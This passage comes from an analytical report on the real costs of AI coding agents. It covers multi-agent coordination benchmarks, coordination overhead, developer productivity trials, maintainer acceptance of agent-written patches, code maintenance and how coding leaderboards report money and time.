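Agents working in the same codebase can also make conflicting edits to the same lines. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had two agents each add a different feature to the same project in separate copies of the code, then merged their changes. The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

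The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. Communicating significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it did not significantly affect success. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the file correctly but failed because they had never discussed the values their functions should use.

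On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues attribute the fall to coordination, but some of it may be due to more features having to work. If each additional agent brought another required feature, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. Coordination probably accounts for the rest of the drop.

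In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured both success and cost. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of tasks, written as if two developers had each given an agent a task without knowing about the other. In the 70 complementary pairs, the agents have to write code that fits together, for instance by agreeing on whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In the 85 contradictory pairs, both tasks change the same code in ways that can't simply be merged, though a programmer who knew about both tasks could satisfy them.

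The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Success means that the final code satisfies both requests. Cost is measured in tokens weighted by approximate price. Both cost and cost per success (cost-of-pass) are relative to one agent doing both jobs, which is set to 1.

| Setting | Success, contradictory | Cost | Cost per success | Success, complementary | Cost | Cost per success |
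|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 86% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| One agent finishes, then the other starts | 54% | 1.18 | 1.4 | 77% | 1.12 | 1.3 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 4.5 | 57% | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| In parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 4.4 | 63% | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| In parallel, with messages at checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 4.6 | 71% | 1.43 | 1.7 |
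| In parallel, with messages and the other's task | 56% | 2.74 | 3.0 | 83% | 1.31 | 1.4 |

On contradictory pairs, free messaging raised the cost by about a fifth and produced two more successes out of 50. The best messaging system reached 32% success but cost 2.23 times as much as one agent. Six combinations of harness and open-weight model showed the same pattern. On contradictory pairs, their success rate averaged 60% for one agent, 19% for two unaware agents and 24% with free messaging.

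Telling each agent the other's exact task, and instructing them to solve both tasks together, made a much larger difference. On contradictory pairs, Opus 4.8 still scored six points below a single agent, but that is a difference of only three pairs out of 50. The evidence for a gap is stronger for the open-weight models, which averaged 48% with this information and 60% as single agents. On complementary pairs, their gap almost disappeared. Most of the loss therefore came from agents not finding out enough about each other's tasks, although they could have asked.

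Part of the problem was that agents often read messages too late. They read less than a quarter of them before their first edit, by which time they had often chosen a design, and they never read about a third. When agents knew both tasks, they usually agreed on who would write the disputed code, and the share of runs with merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. In 15% of these conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew.

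Having the agents work one after the other recovered much of the success lost in parallel work and used about as many tokens. This is a strong argument against parallel work on overlapping tasks, but Mediratta and colleagues didn't measure elapsed time, which parallel work is supposed to save. They also chose tasks that were certain to interact, so the results don't show how often two agents on a real project would conflict.

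### How much of the bill is coordination

A team's bill covers both work that a single agent would also have done and work that exists only because there is a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. They define coordination overhead as

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%$$

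where *T* is the number of turns taken. Overhead was 58% for agents that worked separately and pooled their answers, 263% for agents that debated as equals, 285% for teams with a central coordinator, and 515% for teams that had a coordinator and also let agents talk among themselves.

The formula treats all additional work as coordination. The agents that worked separately didn't talk to each other, so most of their 58% must be something else, such as doing the same work twice. In a team that communicates, some of the additional turns may go into useful checking.

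Kim and colleagues propose four further measures. Message density is the number of messages per turn. Redundancy is how similar the agents' outputs are, measured by comparing numerical representations of their text. Error amplification is how much coordination failures compound as agents interact, estimated from the tokens in the run logs. Coordination efficiency is the success rate *S* divided by relative effort:

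$$E_c = \frac{S}{T_{\text{team}} / T_{\text{single}}}$$

Efficiency here is the inverse of cost-of-pass, with effort counted in turns instead of dollars. If a single agent and a team with a coordinator both solve half their tasks, and the team has 285% overhead, the single agent's efficiency is 0.50 and the team's is 0.13.

On SWE-bench Verified, the teams' average scores were 2% to 15% lower, in relative terms, than the single agents'. Each model attempted only 20 tasks with each kind of team, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the teams showed no gain that would justify their additional turns. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Most of the models they tested already did so on this benchmark.

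In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) break down token use by development phase in ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of a software company and take a project through design, coding, review, testing and documentation. They ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 small projects, such as a chess game. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, documentation 20.1%, writing the initial code 8.6% and design 2.4%. Testing and completing unfinished code took place in only some of the projects.

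In the review phase, a programmer agent and a reviewer agent repeatedly exchange the code and comments on it. Salim and colleagues describe this as the cost of conversation, but a single agent also rereads and corrects its code. They didn't run a single agent on the same projects, so they can't tell how much of the 59.4% came from using multiple agents.

They also interpret the 53.9% share of input tokens as evidence of a "communication tax" on teams. This inference is weak, because single agents can have a much larger share. Fan and colleagues measured about 95% for OpenHands working alone. A share of tokens also isn't the same as a share of the money spent. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, initial coding, which uses mostly output tokens, rises to about 14% of ChatDev's bill, while review stays at about 61%.

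### Waiting for a shared machine

Agents can also delay each other without working on the same code. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gives five agents separate programming tasks but only one machine to run anything on. Each agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, so it can't get far without running that copy.

To get time on the machine, an agent names the position it wants in the queue, how long it needs and how many credits it will pay. The agents can negotiate in private messages before they vote on the order. In the basic setup, each has 1,000 credits and a deadline of 25 minutes per task. Waiting in the queue counts toward the deadline, but negotiating doesn't. Kumar and colleagues excluded negotiation time because some agents otherwise treated it as a penalty and avoided negotiating. The experiment therefore leaves out a delay that a real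 team would have to accept.

The agents had instructions to base the order mainly on bids, but they often appealed to other rules. The most common was to let the shortest job go first, which came up in 44% of rounds with Claude Opus 5. This rule can greatly reduce waiting. If three jobs take 10, 2 and 1 minutes, running them in that order makes the agents wait 7.3 minutes on average, while the reverse order makes them wait 1.3. Newer models also traded favours and formed coalitions, some of which kept other agents out of the better slots.

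The agents didn't always spend their credits well. In one test with GLM-5.3, an agent that started with 500 more credits than the others won first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two thirds of its budget left. Once it had less than a third left, it won 11% of rounds, which is below the 20% it would have won if first places were split evenly among the agents.

Kumar and colleagues did not establish whether bargaining helped the group finish more work, and they did not compare it with a central scheduler. SCARCE therefore shows how agents divide a scarce machine, but not how much work they lost while waiting for it. If the machine costs little compared with the cost of the delay, the simplest remedy is to rent another one.

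### When a team is worth its cost

Teams do best when the work divides into parts that depend little on each other. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1% on financial research, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because several agents could search different sources at once. If the 285% overhead applied there, each additional correct answer cost about as much as ten single-agent attempts. That would be a low price if the answer saved an analyst an afternoon of work. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

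Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, similarly distinguishes broad searches, which suit teams, from most coding, which requires shared context. But some large coding projects have many separable parts. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler in a shared codebase. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

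At $120 an hour, $20,000 pays for about 167 hours of an engineer's time, or roughly a month. Hardly any engineer could write such a compiler in a month, so the agents cost far less than engineers would have. The project took two weeks. If all 16 agents worked throughout and lost nothing to coordination, one agent would have needed about 32 weeks. If half of the team's effort was wasted, one agent would have needed 16 weeks and cost $10,000 less. In that case, using 16 agents was worthwhile if finishing 14 weeks sooner was worth more than $10,000, or about $700 a week.

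The amount wasted is a guess, since it can't be worked out from the total bill. Larger teams may also lose a great deal of time to waiting. Kumar and colleagues cite a report from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which ran hundreds of agents on one codebase for weeks. Cursor found that agents held locks for too long, and a lock keeps other agents from changing the same thing.

### What a log would have to record

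To separate coordination from useful work, an evaluator needs to record what each agent did and which of its results were kept. Destefanis and Aste offer a good starting point by logging every message, file write and file read with its time and size, and treating files as a channel between agents. Their log misses anything an agent reads or writes through shell commands, so a complete log would have to track those too.

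An invented example shows how such a log could be used. A team of four agents finishes a job in one hour for $20, and a single agent finishes it in three hours for $10. The team's log divides the bill as follows:

| Activity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing and reading messages | $2 |
| Work that duplicated or overwrote another agent's | $4 |
| Repairing merge conflicts | $1 |
| Each agent reading files that another had already read | $3 |
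| Everything else | $10 |

The team costs $10 more and saves two hours, so it is worthwhile if an hour of delay costs more than $5. According to the log, better messaging could save at most $2, while clearer ownership of the code might save up to $5 in duplicated work and conflicts.

The cost of a message should include reading it once per recipient and resending it as part of each recipient's history. Mediratta and colleagues measure overwritten work by tracking which of an agent's added lines survive the other agent's turn. When agents took turns on contradictory tasks, 79% of the first agent's lines survived. A merge that produces no conflict still has to pass tests of the combined code, because in 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the agents' changes merged cleanly but didn't work together.

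Waiting should be recorded separately, in minutes, because an agent in a queue uses no tokens and its delay doesn't appear in the bill. Waiting matters only if it delays the finished job. A ten-minute wait delays the whole team if every other agent depends on the one waiting, but it has no effect if no other agent needs that work yet.

The single agent used for comparison should be allowed to spend as much as the team. ParallACT compares teams with a single agent that spent less, which understates the single agent's advantage. On contradictory tasks, two agents that knew each other's task cost 2.74 times as much as one agent. With the same budget, the single agent could make a second attempt and have money left for checking. Kim and colleagues came closer to an equal budget by allowing teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations, but iterations can differ in cost.

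Both sides of the comparison also need repeated runs. Destefanis and Aste collected many of their results twice with identical prompts and the same model. The two sets agreed closely on the chained task, but on the distributed task the average number of messages differed significantly in 13 of 27 configurations. In one of those configurations, the average fell from 31.4 messages per run in the first set to 2.0 in the second.

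## How much human time the agents' code takes

A test suite can grade an agent's code in minutes without anyone reading it. On a real project, somebody has to describe the task, check the result, get mistakes fixed and maintain the code while it is in use. Token bills don't include this human time, which is much harder to measure.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because developers with AI may write longer code or split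 one job into several, which would make them look more productive if the researchers had counted lines or pull requests.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The task times include corrections the developer made after review, but not the time a colleague spent reviewing.

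A two-hour task that takes 19% longer costs an extra $57 at the $150 an hour that METR paid. An agent's attempt at a SWE-bench task often costs less than a dollar in tokens, so even a 1% change in the developer's time, worth $3, would matter more.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because models and harnesses have improved a great deal since. The setting was also unusual. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them well, so AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

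METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new recruits, it estimates that AI shortened tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

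METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer held back the tenth task, the experiment would show no saving. Even with all ten tasks, a regression on the logarithm of time, like the one in the first trial, would put the saving at about 21%, because it gives every task equal weight however long it takes.

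Agents have also made working time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent and turns to another job may wait an hour for the result but spend only five minutes on the task. Some participants told METR that this made their time difficult to report.

Asking people for their own estimates is cheaper but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who at the median thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard their project hardly needs. Both figures may be too high. Developers in the first trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey.

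A newer study design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. At $150 an hour, the roughly 3.6 hours saved are worth about $540, which would justify a much larger token bill. But this was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured goal, and it can't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

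### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from a model. They would have merged 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them.

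To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

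Dividing by 0.68 is right only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. An acceptance rate of 34% would then mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Dividing by rates in that range would give the model in the example a score between 42% and 62%.

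Maintainers refused patches that had passed the tests mainly because the patches were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or didn't properly fix the reported problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models, so ranking models by acceptance could give a different order from ranking them by pass rate.

Many of the refused patches were close to mergeable. If a patch counts as acceptable when the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap falls from 35 points to 24. The human time needed after a refusal therefore varies a lot, because the work ranges from renaming a few variables to starting again.

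METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject good code. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but only among problems that models often failed.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the style problems. But the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

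The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may well write more acceptable code, but they still need supervision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Maintainers on GitHub now make these decisions constantly. Much of the research on them uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by agents, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Acceptance rates vary widely between samples. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers several agents in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's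 form of bookmark), and its counts give an acceptance rate of 61%.

How often maintainers accept agents' code depends a lot on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among fixes by GitHub's Copilot that maintainers had merged or closed without comment, the accepted and rejected ones were similar in description and size. Some maintainers may trust agents more, and some projects may give them easier work. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how good an agent's code is.

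Acceptance rates on GitHub are higher than METR's results with maintainers would suggest, but the two situations differ. On GitHub, a person may choose a suitable task, correct the agent's code before submitting it and have the agent respond to comments. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev doesn't distinguish agents that worked alone from those that helped a person. A pull request also doesn't show how long anyone spent on the code before submitting it, so a high acceptance rate could result from a great deal of human work.

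A rejected pull request doesn't always mean that a reviewer judged the code to be bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which most rejected pull requests were abandoned by their reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests.

There is less evidence on review effort. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that when pull requests needed revision, the changes were about as extensive for Claude Code as for people. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that information available at submission predicted acceptance well, but was much worse at predicting the number of comments and the time to merge, which seem to depend heavily on the project's routines and on when reviewers are free. Time to merge also measures delivery time rather than the time reviewers spend, since a pull request may wait two days for a review that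 takes ten minutes.

### More code than finished software

If people have to review everything that agents write, finished software should increase by less than code does. Two large studies found this pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted autocomplete, then interactive agents, then agents that work unattended. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from about 700 firms up to March 2026. The table shows output after adopting AI as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The developers' figures combine all three kinds of tool, and the firms' figures are for agents.

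| Measure | Developers on GitHub | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 1.30 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Finished work | 1.3 (releases) | no significant change, at most 1.12 (resolved issues) |

The firms' multiples are smaller partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tools. Chen and Stratton also found that reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often after firms adopted agents. They found no evidence that firms were resolving larger issues, which would hide a gain in output.

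Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as a combination of the code that reaches it and the human effort that goes into it. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort, both set to 1 before AI. With equal weights, which are an assumption for this illustration, output is

$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 reflects their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If human effort also increased by 50%, 2.8 times the code would raise output by 80%. Under these assumptions, a team that already has plenty of agents would gain far more from another reviewer than from cheaper tokens.

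Neither study assigned the tools at random. A developer may start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with someone who had been equally active a year earlier, and ran the same analysis on tools without AI as a check. Chen and Stratton rely on differences in how long firms take to approve new software, which they argue have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. These precautions make a causal effect more plausible, but can't rule out every other difference between adopters and non-adopters.

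The increase in code doesn't necessarily contradict METR's first trial. A developer can take longer on each planned task and still produce more code by taking on additional tasks or letting an agent work unattended. The trial also used older tools and developers who knew their projects unusually well, whereas Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers. Showing a conflict would require comparing the same developers, tasks and tools, which nobody has done.

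Trials and observation do agree that visible activity exaggerates the benefit. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. That would be a very large gain, but he doesn't equate eight times the code with eight times the productivity.

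Even a small gain in finished work may pay for the tools. *Can you know if coding agents are worth the cost?* quotes a vice-president with about 100 engineers who spends five figures a month on agents and thinks they help but isn't sure. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the gain in output needed to cover that spending is between 0.6% and 6%. Chen and Stratton's results are compatible with anything from no gain to a 12% gain, so they can't settle whether the agents are worth what such a team spends on them.

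### Maintenance after the merge

Code that is hard to understand takes longer to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among the adopters, which removes trends that affect both groups.

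In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a complexity score by 42%, and both stayed high. He et al. attribute much of the increase in warnings to the projects having more code.

The study by He and colleagues also estimates how much complexity slows later work, but its figure appears to be wrong. It reports that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, but its coefficient of −0.718, on a logarithmic scale, implies a reduction of 39% (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). The 42% increase in complexity they observed would therefore reduce lines added by about 22%, which is too little to explain why the early gain disappeared. He and colleagues also think complexity can't be the whole explanation, and they suspect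 that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

A project counted as an adopter if it contained a Cursor settings file, which shows somebody tried the tool but not how much anyone used it. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited that file wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them. Teams that adopt a new tool may still differ from other teams in ways the records don't capture. The data also come from early versions of Cursor's agent, and newer models may write simpler code.

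*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that, once code had entered a project, developers changed or deleted lines from human-supervised agents at a rate about 28% lower than for human-written lines in the same projects. Most of this difference came from Copilot. The study detected no difference for Devin, a more autonomous agent, but its Devin sample was too small to detect anything less than a threefold difference.

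Code may survive for a long time because it is good or because nobody uses it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) likewise found that developers changed agents' files less often than human-written ones, but notes that the agents' files may have been little used or hard to understand.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found no sign that agents' code needs more bug fixes, but *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study of 182 projects by Xia and Miller, which found that agents' code did need more corrective work.

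People made 87.7% of the later changes to agents' code in the survival study and about 83% in the maintenance study. These shares don't mean that agents' code needs more work than human code. The studies count changes rather than hours, so they don't provide a maintenance cost to add to the price of a patch.

### The cost of a merged feature

The cost of a change that has been through review is a more useful measure than the cost of a passing patch. In *Token Price Is the Wrong Number*, a case report from the consultancy Insight, velimattiv (2026) tried to measure it for one feature, a secure way to log in on a new device. A dozen models built the feature in 29 runs across three harnesses. After each attempt, an automated reviewer running on Claude Opus 4.8 either approved the code or asked for changes. Insight uses the same reviewer to decide what to merge in its own work.

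The cost of getting the feature approved ranged from $5.56 to $69.97, and the time from 26 minutes to nearly three hours. The table shows a selection, with the first run where there were two:

| Model and harness | Review rounds | Coding | Review | Total | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Copilot | 2 | $1.34 | $5.62 | $6.96 | 52 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1 | $7.02 | $4.78 | $11.80 | 43 |
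| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot | 5 | $1.42 | $16.78 | $18.20 | 55 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 1 | $27.04 | $2.89 | $29.93 | 26 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the code for a fifth of what Sonnet 4.6 cost, but it needed so many rounds of review that the finished feature cost more. velimattiv concludes that a cheaper model can be more expensive in the end, though the cheapest feature also came from a cheap model, GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 4.8 saved 17 minutes compared with Sonnet but cost $18 more, so it was the better choice if an hour of delay costs more than about $64. Against Sonnet's slower second run, that threshold would have been $43.

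All these figures leave out human time. If a person reviewed the code at $20 a round, the extra round GPT-5.4-mini needed in one of its two runs would cost far more than all of its coding.

Approval by a model was also weak evidence that the code worked. On a second feature, velimattiv ran 38 of the team's own tests on code that the reviewer had approved. Opus's version passed 30, GPT-5.5's 18 and Sonnet's 16, and further rounds of review hardly changed these numbers. A cost per merged feature therefore means little unless the feature also passes its tests. METR found the opposite mismatch, with maintainers rejecting code that passed the tests.

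Better instructions helped more than better review. On its own, Sonnet 5 passed between 11 and 33 of the 38 tests. With a plan that Opus 4.8 wrote for a few dollars, it passed 27 to 29 in each of four runs. Weaker models gained little or nothing from a plan. These results come from one company's work on two features, so they can't establish how common such results are, and velimattiv warns that most of the striking early results disappeared on a second run.

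On very large jobs, tokens can cost more than people's time. *Can you know if coding agents are worth the cost?* describes how agents converted Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days for $165,000. The work would have taken a small team a year and, by the article's estimate, cost $600,000 or more. The article also gives a hypothetical in which a cheaper model uses about $50,000 of tokens but needs twice as much human guidance, adding ten days of salary. Ten eight-hour days at $120 an hour cost $9,600 per engineer, so the cheaper model would have been the better choice even if it had occupied ten engineers for those days. But it might have failed completely, and finding out would have meant paying for the attempt.

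## What leaderboards report now and what a fuller evaluation would record

Few teams will build a feature 29 times before choosing an agent. Most start from a public leaderboard, so leaving out costs does the most harm there. By late 2026, several leaderboards published what a run cost in money next to its score, and some published how long it took. Zhou and colleagues' description of costs as completely unevaluated was therefore no longer true of money.

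### What the main leaderboards show

The table covers five well-known leaderboards and a newer one, FrontierSWE, which reports more than most. A dash means the figure isn't in the main published results.

| Leaderboard | Score | Money | Elapsed time | Spending on failures | Variation between runs | Coordination | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Average of three benchmarks | Per task | Per task | Not separately | Three attempts, averaged | – | – |
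| SWE-bench | Share resolved | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench | Share resolved | Per full run | – | Tokens per trial, in a chart for version 3.0 | Margin of error | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Share resolved | – | – | – | Not separately | – | – |
| FrontierCode | Quality score and pass rate | In part | – | – | Five attempts, averaged | – | – |
| FrontierSWE | Average score | Per task | Per task | Not separately | Best and worst of five | – | – |

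The official SWE-bench page gives each entry's percentage of tasks solved. The benchmark's maintainers studied cost in a separate post on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, where they reported that GPT-5-mini scored about five points below GPT-5 and was far cheaper.

An outside evaluator went further with the same tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 88 systems, most with cost, tokens and time per task. These five all ran in mini-SWE-agent:

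| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 9 min 37 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 | 4 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | 3 min 2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | 3 min 21 s |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 | 1 h 4 min |

Someone who looked only at the score would pick Opus 5 and pay $1.19 more per task than with DeepSeek, for a lead of three tasks in 500. Identical runs of one system often differ by more than three tasks. The extra cost hardly matters to a developer with one bug, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a month would pay $11,900 more each month. Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models in September because scores had got so close to the maximum. When scores are that close, cost and time become the most useful differences between systems.

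On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, the top two entries scored 83.8% and 83.1%, with margins of just over one point, and cost $553 and $2,059. Version 4.0 has a closer match still. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but Astra's run cost $3,300 and Sol's $600. The highest scorer in that table, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 64.8% for $4,700. (Newer models have since overtaken it, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place with 67.2%.)

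The scores suggest that each run made five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 330 attempts. In that case, Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 22 more attempts than Sol for an extra $4,100, or about $186 per additional success. A team whose tasks would each take an engineer several hours should still prefer Opus 5.5, if its lead is real. Based on the published costs, Sol is a better choice than Astra unless Astra is much faster, which readers can't check because the table doesn't report time.

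Terminal-Bench sets its time limits so that they don't affect the score. For version 4.0, the organisers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that left the scores unchanged. Every agent now gets eight hours per task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time. The score is a cleaner measure of ability as a result, but it no longer reflects speed. Time limits used to matter more, and in Terminal-Bench (2025) the organisers explained that they had objected to an entry with altered limits because extra time can make a task easier.

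Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard reports neither spending nor time. Some older entries had a spending cap and a limit of 50 turns, while the others had no spending cap and a limit of 250 turns. Most of its margins of error match the textbook formula for one attempt at each of 731 tasks, so they can't separate variation between runs from variation due to the choice of tasks. For the revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues report average spending per task in an appendix. The averages are $2.90 for the runs in Claude Code, $2.30 for GPT-6 Astra and $3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

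Cognition's FrontierCode comes closest to grading what a reviewer would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading rules. Some rules are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. Code that fails a blocker scores zero, and other code earns points for qualities such as style and readability. The grading covers whether code is acceptable, but not how long a person would take to determine that.

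FrontierCode runs each model five times at every effort setting and publishes the score from the best setting. This favours expensive settings even when the extra reasoning raises the score only slightly. On the 50 hardest tasks in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, but GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens. The coding-tool maker Cursor takes a better approach with its own benchmark, CursorBench, which according to Epoch AI reports the score, cost, tokens and number of steps at each effort setting.

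FrontierSWE has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, and allows 20 hours for each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the leaderboard publishes the average, best and worst results of five trials, and the average cost and elapsed time. But neither it nor the other five leaderboards reports coordination or human minutes.

### How Artificial Analysis measures cost and time

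The Coding Agent Index is the most detailed of the general leaderboards. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1 is the equally weighted average of three benchmarks: Artificial Analysis' own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 tasks) and a set of 124 questions about how a codebase works. Each agent makes three attempts per task. An attempt scores zero if it crashes, runs out of time or ends in a safety refusal.

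The average cost gives each benchmark equal weight too. If *c*_bij is the cost of attempt *j* at task *i* in benchmark *b*, and benchmark *b* has *N*_b tasks, the published cost per task is

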